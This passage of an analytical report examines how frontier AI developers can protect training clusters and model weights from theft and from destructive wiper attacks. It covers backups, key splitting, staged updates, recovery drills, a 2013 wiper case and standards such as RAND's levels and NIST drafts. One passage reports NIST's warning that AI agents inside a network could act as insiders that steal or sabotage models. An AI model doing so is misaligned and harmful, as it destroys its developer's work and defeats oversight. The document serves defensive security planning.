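Completely disconnecting the protected network from outside networks would help against both theft and destruction, because intruders could no longer send it commands or malware remotely. Someone could still carry malware in by hand. RAND cites a news report that the people behind Stuxnet used a mechanic to carry the malware into Iran's Natanz nuclear facility on a USB device.

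The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits would prevent theft without hindering legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously hamper researchers.

#### Few copies of the weights

Every copy of the weights is another target. RAND recommends keeping them in a small number of central locations and letting no more than 20 people make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy.

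These rules do not stop a saboteur, who has no need to make a copy. Fewer copies also mean fewer files to erase.

#### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work with it. Confidential computing protects data during that work by processing it in a part of the chip isolated from the rest of the machine. Guo and Tomlinson explain that even the operating system and the data centre's staff cannot access the data there.

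For model weights, RAND recommends creating the decryption key inside a protected area that never releases it, runs only approved code and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, but the versions available for GPUs in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks.

A saboteur can do damage without reading the weights. An administrator who cannot see into the protected area can still switch off the server, and anyone with permission to write to the disk can replace the encrypted file with zeros. If the only copy of the key is inside a server that an attacker destroys, the owner also loses everything encrypted with it.

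### Controls that help only against destruction

#### Copies that an attacker cannot reach or change

CCB recommends the "3-2-1-1" rule, under which an organisation keeps three copies of its data on two types of storage, with one copy at another site and one either disconnected from the network or impossible to alter.

A disconnected backup is safe from malware until someone connects it to add new data. If the wiper runs while the backup is connected, it may erase that too. An operator can guard against this by alternating between two sets of disks or tapes, so that one is always disconnected.

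An unalterable copy stays online, but the storage system blocks everyone, even an administrator with full rights, from changing or deleting it before a set date. CCB recommends locking copies for at least 30 days, and preferably 60 to 90. Ninety daily copies of a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take up 1.26 petabytes, about half a percent of the storage Meta had for Llama 3.

After a nine-month intrusion like the one in 2013, all of these backups would date from after the break-in, but they could still be very useful. Weights and training data may be unharmed, and the operator can check them for tampering. Operating system copies from that period are riskier because they may contain the attackers' tools. An operator should therefore keep clean installation software, which takes up little space, for much longer than checkpoints.

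#### Delayed deletion and second approvals

With delayed deletion, the storage system hides a deleted file but keeps it for a fixed time, such as 14 days. It also keeps the old version when a program overwrites a file. If an attacker deleted every checkpoint, the operator could restore them all within minutes without copying anything from another site. However, an attacker with full control of the storage system might be able to turn off the delay or wipe the disks directly, so the operator still needs an offline or unalterable copy.

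With two-person approval, an attacker can't erase everything using one stolen administrator account. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* reports that CISA recommended second approvals for device wipes, scripts and configuration changes. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Microsoft gave similar advice and included changes to administrators' roles among the actions needing approval. If role changes didn't need approval, an attacker with one account could create a second administrator to approve the wiping.

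An attacker who controls the BMCs could still overwrite disks without sending the storage system a delete request, so the requirement for a second approval has to cover the BMCs too.

#### Separate administrators for backups

If one administrator login controls both the cluster and its backups, an attacker who steals it could destroy both. CCB recommends using special accounts for backups and keeping backup servers in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network.

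It also matters which machine starts the copying. If the cluster sends its checkpoints to the backup system, it needs a login there, which an attacker could steal. If the backup system fetches them instead, the cluster needs no such login. But the backup system then needs permission to read the weights, so a thief who breaks into it can take them.

The Department of Homeland Security lists central backup servers among the systems that could spread destructive malware, because they connect to many other machines. A backup server that fetches checkpoints should be allowed to read files on the cluster but not to install or run anything there.

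#### Staged updates

The Department of Homeland Security recommends sending out patches in stages to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the patch management system. In a cluster, the first group of machines to be patched should be no larger than the number of spares, so that losing it would not hold up training for long. ByteDance's four spares for a job on 1,024 machines would allow a first group of up to four.

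Staging works for operating systems and firmware but not for the job scheduler, because a large training job has to start on all its machines at once. An attacker could submit a wiper as a job. The operator can reduce this risk by running jobs without root rights or permission to delete backups.

Staged updates do little against theft. A thief who sends malware through the update system may need to infect only one machine with access to the weights, and that machine could be in the first group to receive the update.

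#### Firmware recovery

Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that checks other software before it runs. It can stop a server from starting with malicious firmware. This protects the model against theft and tampering, but a saboteur who wants to disable the server still succeeds if it does not start.

To repair itself, the server also needs a protected spare copy of good firmware. Some servers have one for their main firmware. The operator should check whether the BMCs, network cards and accelerators each have one too, since a technician may have to repair by hand any part that doesn't.

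#### Rehearsed rebuilding

CCB recommends testing backups at least once a month, talking through a simulated attack every three months and holding a full-scale drill every year. The Department of Homeland Security lists what a recovery team needs, including installation software, firmware, saved configurations, network diagrams, licence keys and contact details. It also recommends printed instructions, because staff may not be able to open the electronic ones after an attack.

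A drill on part of a cluster can be fairly cheap. Suppose an operator with 12,500 servers takes 100 of them out of use for two days and rebuilds them from offline copies, as though it had lost the management plane. At the earlier assumed cost of $4.8 million a day for the whole cluster, the drill would use $76,800 of computing time. If the practice shortened a real recovery by two days, it would save $9.6 million. With a 1% yearly risk of attack, the expected saving is $96,000 a year, enough to pay for an annual drill. With a 0.1% risk, the saving would not cover the drill unless it was also useful for accidents such as fires.

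### When more copies help thieves

Extra copies reduce the risk of losing a model but increase the risk of theft. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and a 5% chance of being lost, and that these events are independent. With three copies:

chance that a thief gets at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>3</sup> = 2.97%

chance that the owner loses all three = 0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.0125%

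| Copies | Chance of theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.0125% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.0006% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second copy. It lowers the chance of total loss by 4.75 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about 1 point. The third copy adds almost as much risk of theft but lowers the chance of total loss by only 0.24 points.

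With these figures, a second copy is worth having unless theft would be more than 4.8 times as bad for the owner as losing the model. A third is worth having only if losing the model would be at least 4.1 times as bad as theft. A developer that considers its model dangerous if stolen might therefore stop at two copies.

These calculations assume that the risks to each copy are independent. If one account can erase all three copies, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over, the chance of total loss is 5%, the same as with a single copy. The chance of theft is still 2.97%, so the extra copies leave the owner worse off.

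Even a small shared weakness can outweigh the benefit of more copies. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker takes over an account that can erase every copy, the total risk of losing three otherwise independent copies is about 1.01%, some 80 times the risk without such an account. Removing that account's ability to erase one of the copies would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth copy.

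#### Splitting the keys

Encrypting backups lets an owner keep more copies with less risk of theft, because a stolen backup is useless without the key. If the owner encrypts two of the three copies and protects the key well, the risk of theft falls from 2.97% to little more than the live copy's 1%. But the owner could lose the backups by losing the key.

If one person holds the key, a thief needs to rob or bribe only that person, and one accident can make every backup useless. The owner can instead split the key into shares so that, for example, any two of three holders can rebuild it.

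Suppose the key is 42. A computer picks a random number, 13, and adds it to the key once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives them shares of 55, 68 and 81. The first two holders can subtract 55 from 68 to get 13, then subtract 13 from 55 to get 42. The first holder alone cannot tell whether 55 is 42 + 13, 40 + 15 or some other sum. Real systems use much longer numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing. Similar methods can require three or more holders to combine their shares.

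The next table assumes that each holder has a 1% chance of having their share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, again independently.

| How the owner stores the key | Chance that a thief can rebuild it | Chance that the owner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| Three holders, each with the whole key | 2.97% | 0.0125% |
| Three shares, all needed | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.73% |
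| Five shares, any three needed | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Requiring every share is very safe against theft but would be a poor choice for a backup, because losing one share makes the data unreadable. Using five shares, any three of which are enough, protects against both theft and loss much better than relying on a single holder.

Even then, the chance of losing the key is about nine times the 0.0125% chance of losing all three copies of the data. Another copy would reduce the total risk only slightly, so the owner would gain more by protecting the shares.

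If all five holders keep their key shares in the same password manager on the company network, one wiper could destroy every share. The holders should keep the shares offline in different places and practise rebuilding the key during recovery drills.

For its highest level of protection against theft, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, even if "those data are lost forever". This removes a route that a thief might exploit, such as tricking staff into issuing a replacement, but it also lets a saboteur make the weights useless by destroying the few bytes of the key. Splitting the backup keys would probably break this rule, but the small extra risk of theft seems worth accepting for a model that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to retrain.

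#### Getting backups past the outgoing limit

A strict limit on outgoing data can also block backups. At RAND's highest security level, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. At that rate, one 14-terabyte checkpoint would take more than 23 years to copy out. RAND makes an exception for weights sealed in tamper-proof hardware, but in 2024 it knew of no such hardware.

RAND's less strict levels allow full copies if several people approve them, including a senior executive. That may work for monthly backups but would be awkward for daily ones. In the earlier example, daily offline copies saved up to $28.8 million compared with weekly ones.

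One compromise is to make daily copies in a separate storage room that has its own administrators and is behind the same limit on outgoing data. Once a month, after the necessary approvals, staff could take an encrypted copy to another site. A wiper that missed the storage room would destroy at most about a day of training, while a fire that destroyed the whole site could mean losing a month.

### Whether good basic security is enough

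A developer might reasonably argue that it doesn't need a separate plan for destruction, because intruders who cannot get administrator rights can neither steal the model nor erase it. In 2022 CISA reported that a lack of basic protections had repeatedly exposed critical infrastructure to damaging intrusions. The same was true of the Polish wind and solar farms, where default passwords let attackers wipe control computers.

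This is a good argument for spending on the shared controls first. But CISA's examples of basic protections include backups, so even its version of basic security goes beyond keeping intruders out.

Prevention also fails too often to rely on alone. IAPS points out that Chinese state hackers have stayed in important American networks unnoticed for months or years, and that foreign governments frequently break into highly secure government systems. In 2024, RAND did not think that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the highest of RAND's five security levels, estimated that most frontier developers were then only approaching the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Some have probably improved since.

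Thiergart also argues that recovery time could decide a close race. If saboteurs hit the leading developer just as AI begins to speed up AI research, that developer might never catch up. Nobody knows whether recovery would take days, weeks or months. These are reasons to prevent sabotage and to measure recovery time in drills.

Suppose the yearly risk of a wiping attack is 1%. In the earlier examples, an attack cost $192 million if recovery went badly and took 40 days, and $52.8 million if a day-old offline copy survived and recovery took 11 days. Better recovery would therefore reduce the expected yearly loss by roughly $1.4 million.

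| | Expected yearly loss at 1% risk | Expected yearly loss at 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40-day recovery | $1.92 million | $960,000 |
| 11-day recovery | $528,000 | $264,000 |

Here, better recovery reduces the expected loss more than halving the risk of an attack does. Prevention still matters because it also protects against theft, which no backup can undo. A developer worried mainly about stolen weights therefore has good reason to spend nearly all its security budget on keeping intruders out, but one that is also worried about destruction needs to spend some of it on recovery.

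### The controls tested against the 2013 attack

Controls that work only against theft would not have interrupted any step of the 2013 attack. A limit on outgoing data, for example, might have reduced what the attackers could copy in the months beforehand, but it would not have stopped the erasing.

| Step | Effect of controls against both | Effect of controls against destruction only |
|---|---|---|
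| Getting into the networks | Unknown, because the way in is unknown | None |
| Exploring for nine months | Monitoring might have exposed the attackers | None |
| Taking over patch management servers | Hardware keys would have stopped the use of stolen passwords, and separated networks might have blocked access | None |
| Sending the fake update | Little once the attackers controlled the servers | Staged updates or second approvals could have kept it from most PCs |
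| Logging in to Unix servers | Having no saved root logins would have stopped this route | None |
| Erasing computers | Security software might have stopped some of the wipers | Offline copies would have survived |
| Rebuilding | None | Rehearsals and clean installation software could have made it faster |

Martin recommends requiring two-factor logins and allowing administrators to log in only from internal systems. Two-factor logins would have made stolen passwords much less useful, but would not have stopped the attackers from skipping the login through a flaw, as they did at one victim, apparently Nonghyup. Restricting logins to internal systems would have helped little by itself, because the attackers were already inside. The companies would have needed to allow logins only from a few administrators' computers and protect those computers especially well.

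Martin thinks complete prevention was unlikely. He suggests that keeping the attackers out of the patch management system could have delayed the attack or forced North Korea to settle for a much smaller one. The attackers would still have had their remote-access trojan, but they would have needed another way to reach tens of thousands of machines.

Removing the saved root passwords would have protected many Unix servers but not the office PCs. Staged updates would have protected most PCs, but the malware could still have wiped servers whose passwords were saved on the first PCs to receive it. The companies therefore needed both controls, and should have kept administrators' PCs out of the first group to receive updates.

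Offline copies would have let the companies restore data that the wiper reached, including backups on shared storage connected to the Unix servers, but they would not have kept the cash machines working on the afternoon of 20 March.

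## What standards and company commitments say about destruction

Since 2024, researchers, government agencies and industry groups have published guidance on securing frontier AI, and developers have made commitments. Most of this work began with concern about model theft. Protection against destruction comes mainly from older, general security rules that apply to training clusters without mentioning them.

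### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of a model's weights. It acknowledges that integrity and availability also matter but leaves them out. Its list of attacks covers ways to reach and extract the weights, so it does not include wiping a cluster.

RAND assumes that the need for availability makes a model harder to secure. Customers expect to use the model online at any time, so its developer can't isolate it completely. This applies less to a training cluster, which has no customers to serve.

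RAND defines its five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and some of these measures would also hinder a wiper.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure that would also help against a wiper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Backup and recovery tools |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Hardware security keys |
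| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Regular comparison of software with a clean reference copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected by hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network |

RAND lists backup tools at its lowest security level, so a developer that works through the levels in order should have some. But RAND groups them with passwords and permissions, as protection for assets other than the weights. A developer could in principle reach the fifth level without ever restoring a checkpoint from an offline copy.

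RAND did not present its security levels as a complete standard, and it warned that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs. That warning matters more now that security specialists use the levels as shorthand for how secure a developer is. A developer's level is a poor guide to how quickly the developer could recover from a wiping attack.

Later proposals cover sabotage as well as theft. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* outlines a national programme to protect American AI from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". Nevo also led the RAND study, so the change probably reflects a broader view of the problem. IAPS's *After Mythos*, published in 2026, recommends securing weights against both theft and sabotage. But "sabotage" does not always include wiping, so developers need more specific requirements.

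### The draft standard for the highest level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn RAND's fifth security level into requirements. Their task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They write that a state with those resources might want to acquire a rival's AI capabilities or prevent the rival from developing them, so they make availability a goal alongside confidentiality and integrity.

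The draft does not yet contain much to achieve that goal. It adapts ten families of controls from NIST's general security catalogue, including access control and personnel security, but omits contingency planning. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's similar catalogue, that family covers backups, recovery, and alternate sites for storing and processing data. A company would need these most after a wiping attack.

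The gap is probably temporary. Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. They plan to base the complete standard on an existing set of US defence requirements, which incorporates the strictest federal rules for cloud services, and those rules already cover backups and recovery.

Some preparations for recovery also take years. A second site for 20 petabytes of training data needs a building, and if the site also stores weights, it needs the same costly protection as the first. Including that requirement in the first draft would help developers who are planning data centres now.

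Several of the draft's measures would help against destruction as well as theft. The network has no outside connections, and machines with direct access to the weights may run only tested and signed code, so a wiper should not be able to start on those machines. Because accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, an attacker who controlled a server would have trouble disabling its accelerators by installing damaged firmware.

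Other measures make theft harder but give saboteurs new opportunities. Each network link between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. A spy has to defeat every device, but a saboteur can cut the link by disabling any one of them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to provide backups for encryptors that close the link when they fail.

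To prevent theft, accelerators may also erase sensitive data when they detect physical tampering. If one chip did this, the operator could treat it as an ordinary hardware fault, but an intruder who set off the sensors in many machines could stop a training run.

The draft's guidance on buildings draws on American rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. Which rules apply depends on whether the developer worries only about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and other threats. A developer could therefore follow this part of the draft by applying only the rules for theft.

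Systems that hold the weights must stay within a single facility, and large transfers between facilities must travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. This might make offline backups easier, because staff who already carry such media between sites could keep one set disconnected.

### NIST's drafts and the general standards

Guo and Tomlinson consider a wider range of harm than RAND did. They warn that insiders could steal or sabotage models, and count AI agents as insiders because agents can act on their own inside the network. They also warn that tampered hardware could enable sabotage.

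The denial-of-service section of Guo and Tomlinson's draft describes three kinds of attack. An attacker can flood a model with requests that take unusually heavy computation, keep live data from reaching a training run in time, or attack the power and cooling systems. The first two do damage only while they last, but the third can do permanent damage because a cooling failure can destroy hardware, as the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out. Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling to a separate NIST project, so their draft does not deal with the most destructive of the three.

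They give fault tolerance as one benefit of training a model across several data centres. The main new danger they see is that attackers could target the connections between sites and intercept traffic. They do not discuss whether one administrator's account could erase every site, which matters more for destruction.

Their advice on keeping a training run going covers spare hardware, monitoring and checkpoints. They wrote it for "complex hardware and software glitches" and do not mention wipers or offline backups in it. An operator could follow all of this advice and still lose every checkpoint to an intruder with permission to delete them.

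The advice on human oversight comes closer to addressing destruction. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as deploying a new model. Deleting the last checkpoints of a long training run is at least as critical, so NIST could close part of the gap by adding it as an example.

Guo and Tomlinson invited comments on the July draft until 25 September 2026. That draft was apparently still the latest version in early December, so NIST may yet add protection against destruction.

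A second NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), does include recovery. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, Recover is one of its six parts, but the profile refers readers to other documents instead of giving specific instructions. It may prompt a developer to plan for recovery, but they still have to work out how to rebuild a cluster.

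The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. Its report, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), concludes that the standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. It recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline, a set of controls for systems whose failure would do severe harm, and adapting it to training clusters.

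This would also be a good start for protection against destruction. The baseline already requires backups, restoration tests and a separate storage site. NIST's catalogue also has a control requiring two people to approve the deletion of backups, but the baseline leaves it out. A standard for training clusters should make it compulsory.

FAI also notes that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to respond to an intrusion. In the earlier example, stopping the cluster for a day to investigate would cost $4.8 million, while a wiping attack would cost $81.6 million. If stopping were certain to prevent the attack, it would be worthwhile when the chance of an attack was above about 6%. Security staff may not be able to estimate that chance in the middle of the night, so the company should agree beforehand on which warning signs justify a stop.

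FAI also recommends response plans for AI-specific incidents, such as stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged training data. The loss of an entire cluster warrants its own plan, because staff would have to rebuild the management systems before they could examine a checkpoint.

IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and called for one to be developed in phases. It mentions sabotage as a danger, but the three attack techniques it identifies as most neglected are mainly useful for theft: reading secrets from a chip's electrical or electromagnetic emissions, tampering with hardware before delivery, and getting model weights out of the building. Only hardware tampering could easily be used for sabotage too. If standard-setters follow the same priorities, recovery from an attack may have to wait for a later phase.

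### Company commitments and the law

By the time of RAND's report, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that required stronger protection as their models' capabilities became more dangerous. RAND noted that such policies often specified which attackers the protection should stop, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

The commitments became more specific in 2025, but theft remained the main concern. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 that May and said the security measures made weights harder to steal. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to set how well weights should be protected from exfiltration. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models above certain capability thresholds.

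The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar focus. Developers that sign it promise adequate security against the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft. Measures to keep intruders out would also help against wiper attacks, since an attacker who wipes a cluster has usually gained unauthorised access. But the promise concerns the danger a model could pose to the public after a breach, and an erased model poses no such danger.

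California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Overwriting weights with zeros is arguably a modification, but even then the requirement covers preventing the damage, and a developer could meet it without planning how to repair it.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a framework that draws on both the European code and the Californian law. The framework compares a model's risks with a series of tiers to decide whether the developer should develop, release or use it. This approach helps explain why theft gets so much attention. A thief can remove a model's safeguards and use it to hurt people, whereas the loss from a wiped training run falls mainly on the company. Rules about public safety can therefore reasonably put theft first. The case for regulating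 recovery is stronger when the public depends on the computers an attacker might destroy.

### AI data centres as critical infrastructure

The American Security Project thinks the public already depends on AI data centres and proposes making them the 17th critical infrastructure sector in the United States, alongside sectors such as energy and water. The government would set minimum standards for their physical security and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would get more money and staff.

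Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a 2024 presidential memorandum already designated data centres as a critical part of American infrastructure. The American Security Project replies, in effect, that the memorandum did not give them their own sector. These claims can both be right, because data centres fall under several existing sectors. The problem is that no single agency is responsible for protecting them or leading the response to an attack.

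The American Security Project's proposal deals with availability more directly than the others. Its goal is "continuity of compute", which means keeping AI data centres running through attacks and accidents. But it focuses mainly on AI that government agencies and infrastructure operators use every day. A developer could lose a training run without interrupting any of those services, so standards written to protect them might not cover the developer's training cluster.

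The recommended remedy, redundancy up to a complete duplicate of a data centre's power, cooling and AI hardware, also suits those services better. For the 100,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example, a duplicate would cost about $1.75 billion a year at the same assumed price, while the expected loss from a wiping attack, at a 1% yearly risk, was $816,000 a year. A duplicate would therefore make no financial sense as protection against wipers alone. Leaving one idle would also be hard to justify because, as the American Security Project itself notes, demand for AI computing exceeds supply.

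A duplicate would also need its own administrators, or one attacker could erase both. A single offline copy would protect the data better for a tiny fraction of the cost, but it could not keep the service running.

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion more investment in AI computing by 2030, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. More data centres would help a developer resume training after an attack, but only if it still had its data and could get capacity in them.

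### Whether market forces already protect availability

Banerjee and Aarne leave availability out of *AI Integrity* because they consider it "well-addressed by market incentives". Outages reduce revenue and damage customer relations, so companies already have strong reasons to prevent them. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, a standard for training clusters can focus on theft and tampering.

The incentive is strong for services with customers. Lee reports that a five-hour outage in 2021 cost Amazon Web Services $34 million in revenue. A training cluster has no customers, but its owner still pays for idle chips during an outage and earns revenue from the delayed model later.

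Companies may have a stronger market incentive to prevent destruction than theft. IAPS argues that companies underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach, including harm to national security, falls on others. This argument is convincing for stolen weights, which could endanger people who have never dealt with the developer. But when a wiper stops a training run, most of the immediate loss falls on the company that could have prevented it.

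The incentive also seems to work. Developers copy checkpoints outside the cluster and have automated most of their recovery from faults. In 2013 Shinhan restored its banking systems in about two hours, which suggests that the bank had prepared for outages, though it did not prevent the attack.

But a company that pays for uptime usually buys protection from everyday faults. On a cluster of about 100,000 accelerators, Meta's method of restarting only the affected group of machines would raise the share of time spent training by an estimated 36 percentage points. At the assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, the extra training time is worth about $630 million a year, more than 700 times the expected yearly loss from wiping attacks at a 1% risk.

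A developer would be right to put most of its reliability budget into handling faults, but wrong to assume that the same spending also stops attackers. Stryker had strong commercial reasons to keep its factories running, yet attackers erased tens of thousands of its laptops through its own management system.

Companies also learn about faults faster than about attacks, because faults happen so often that engineers soon find out whether their protections work. No attacker is known to have wiped a frontier training cluster, so a developer could have useless backups for years without losing any money. Regular drills can provide some of the missing experience, but they take time away from work with more obvious benefits.

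Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have similar reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but think integrity still gets too little attention because few people have studied it. Few people have studied the deliberate destruction of training clusters either, so it may be neglected for the same reason. Banerjee and Aarne are persuasive about ordinary outages, but they have not shown that market incentives also lead companies to protect against wipers.

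A company's calculations may also leave out harm to its country. According to the American Security Project, CISA reported in 2024 that China had kept access to American infrastructure networks for at least five years in order to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. An attacker with that aim would time an outage to do the most national harm. Even if the developer still lost only 17 days of computing time, the government might have needed the model during that period.

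Which protections a company has an incentive to buy depends largely on their cost. At a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is large enough to justify recovery drills and probably offline copies of the checkpoints, so a well-informed company should pay for these even if no law requires them.

Spare parts are harder to justify. If a replacement motherboard costs $5,000, keeping one for each of 12,500 servers would cost $62.5 million. If the spares avoided $60 million of idle time after a firmware attack, and the yearly risk of such an attack was 1%, the expected saving would be only $600,000 a year. The parts would be obsolete long before the savings covered their cost. A government that wanted a cluster to survive that kind of attack would probably have to require the spares or help pay for them.
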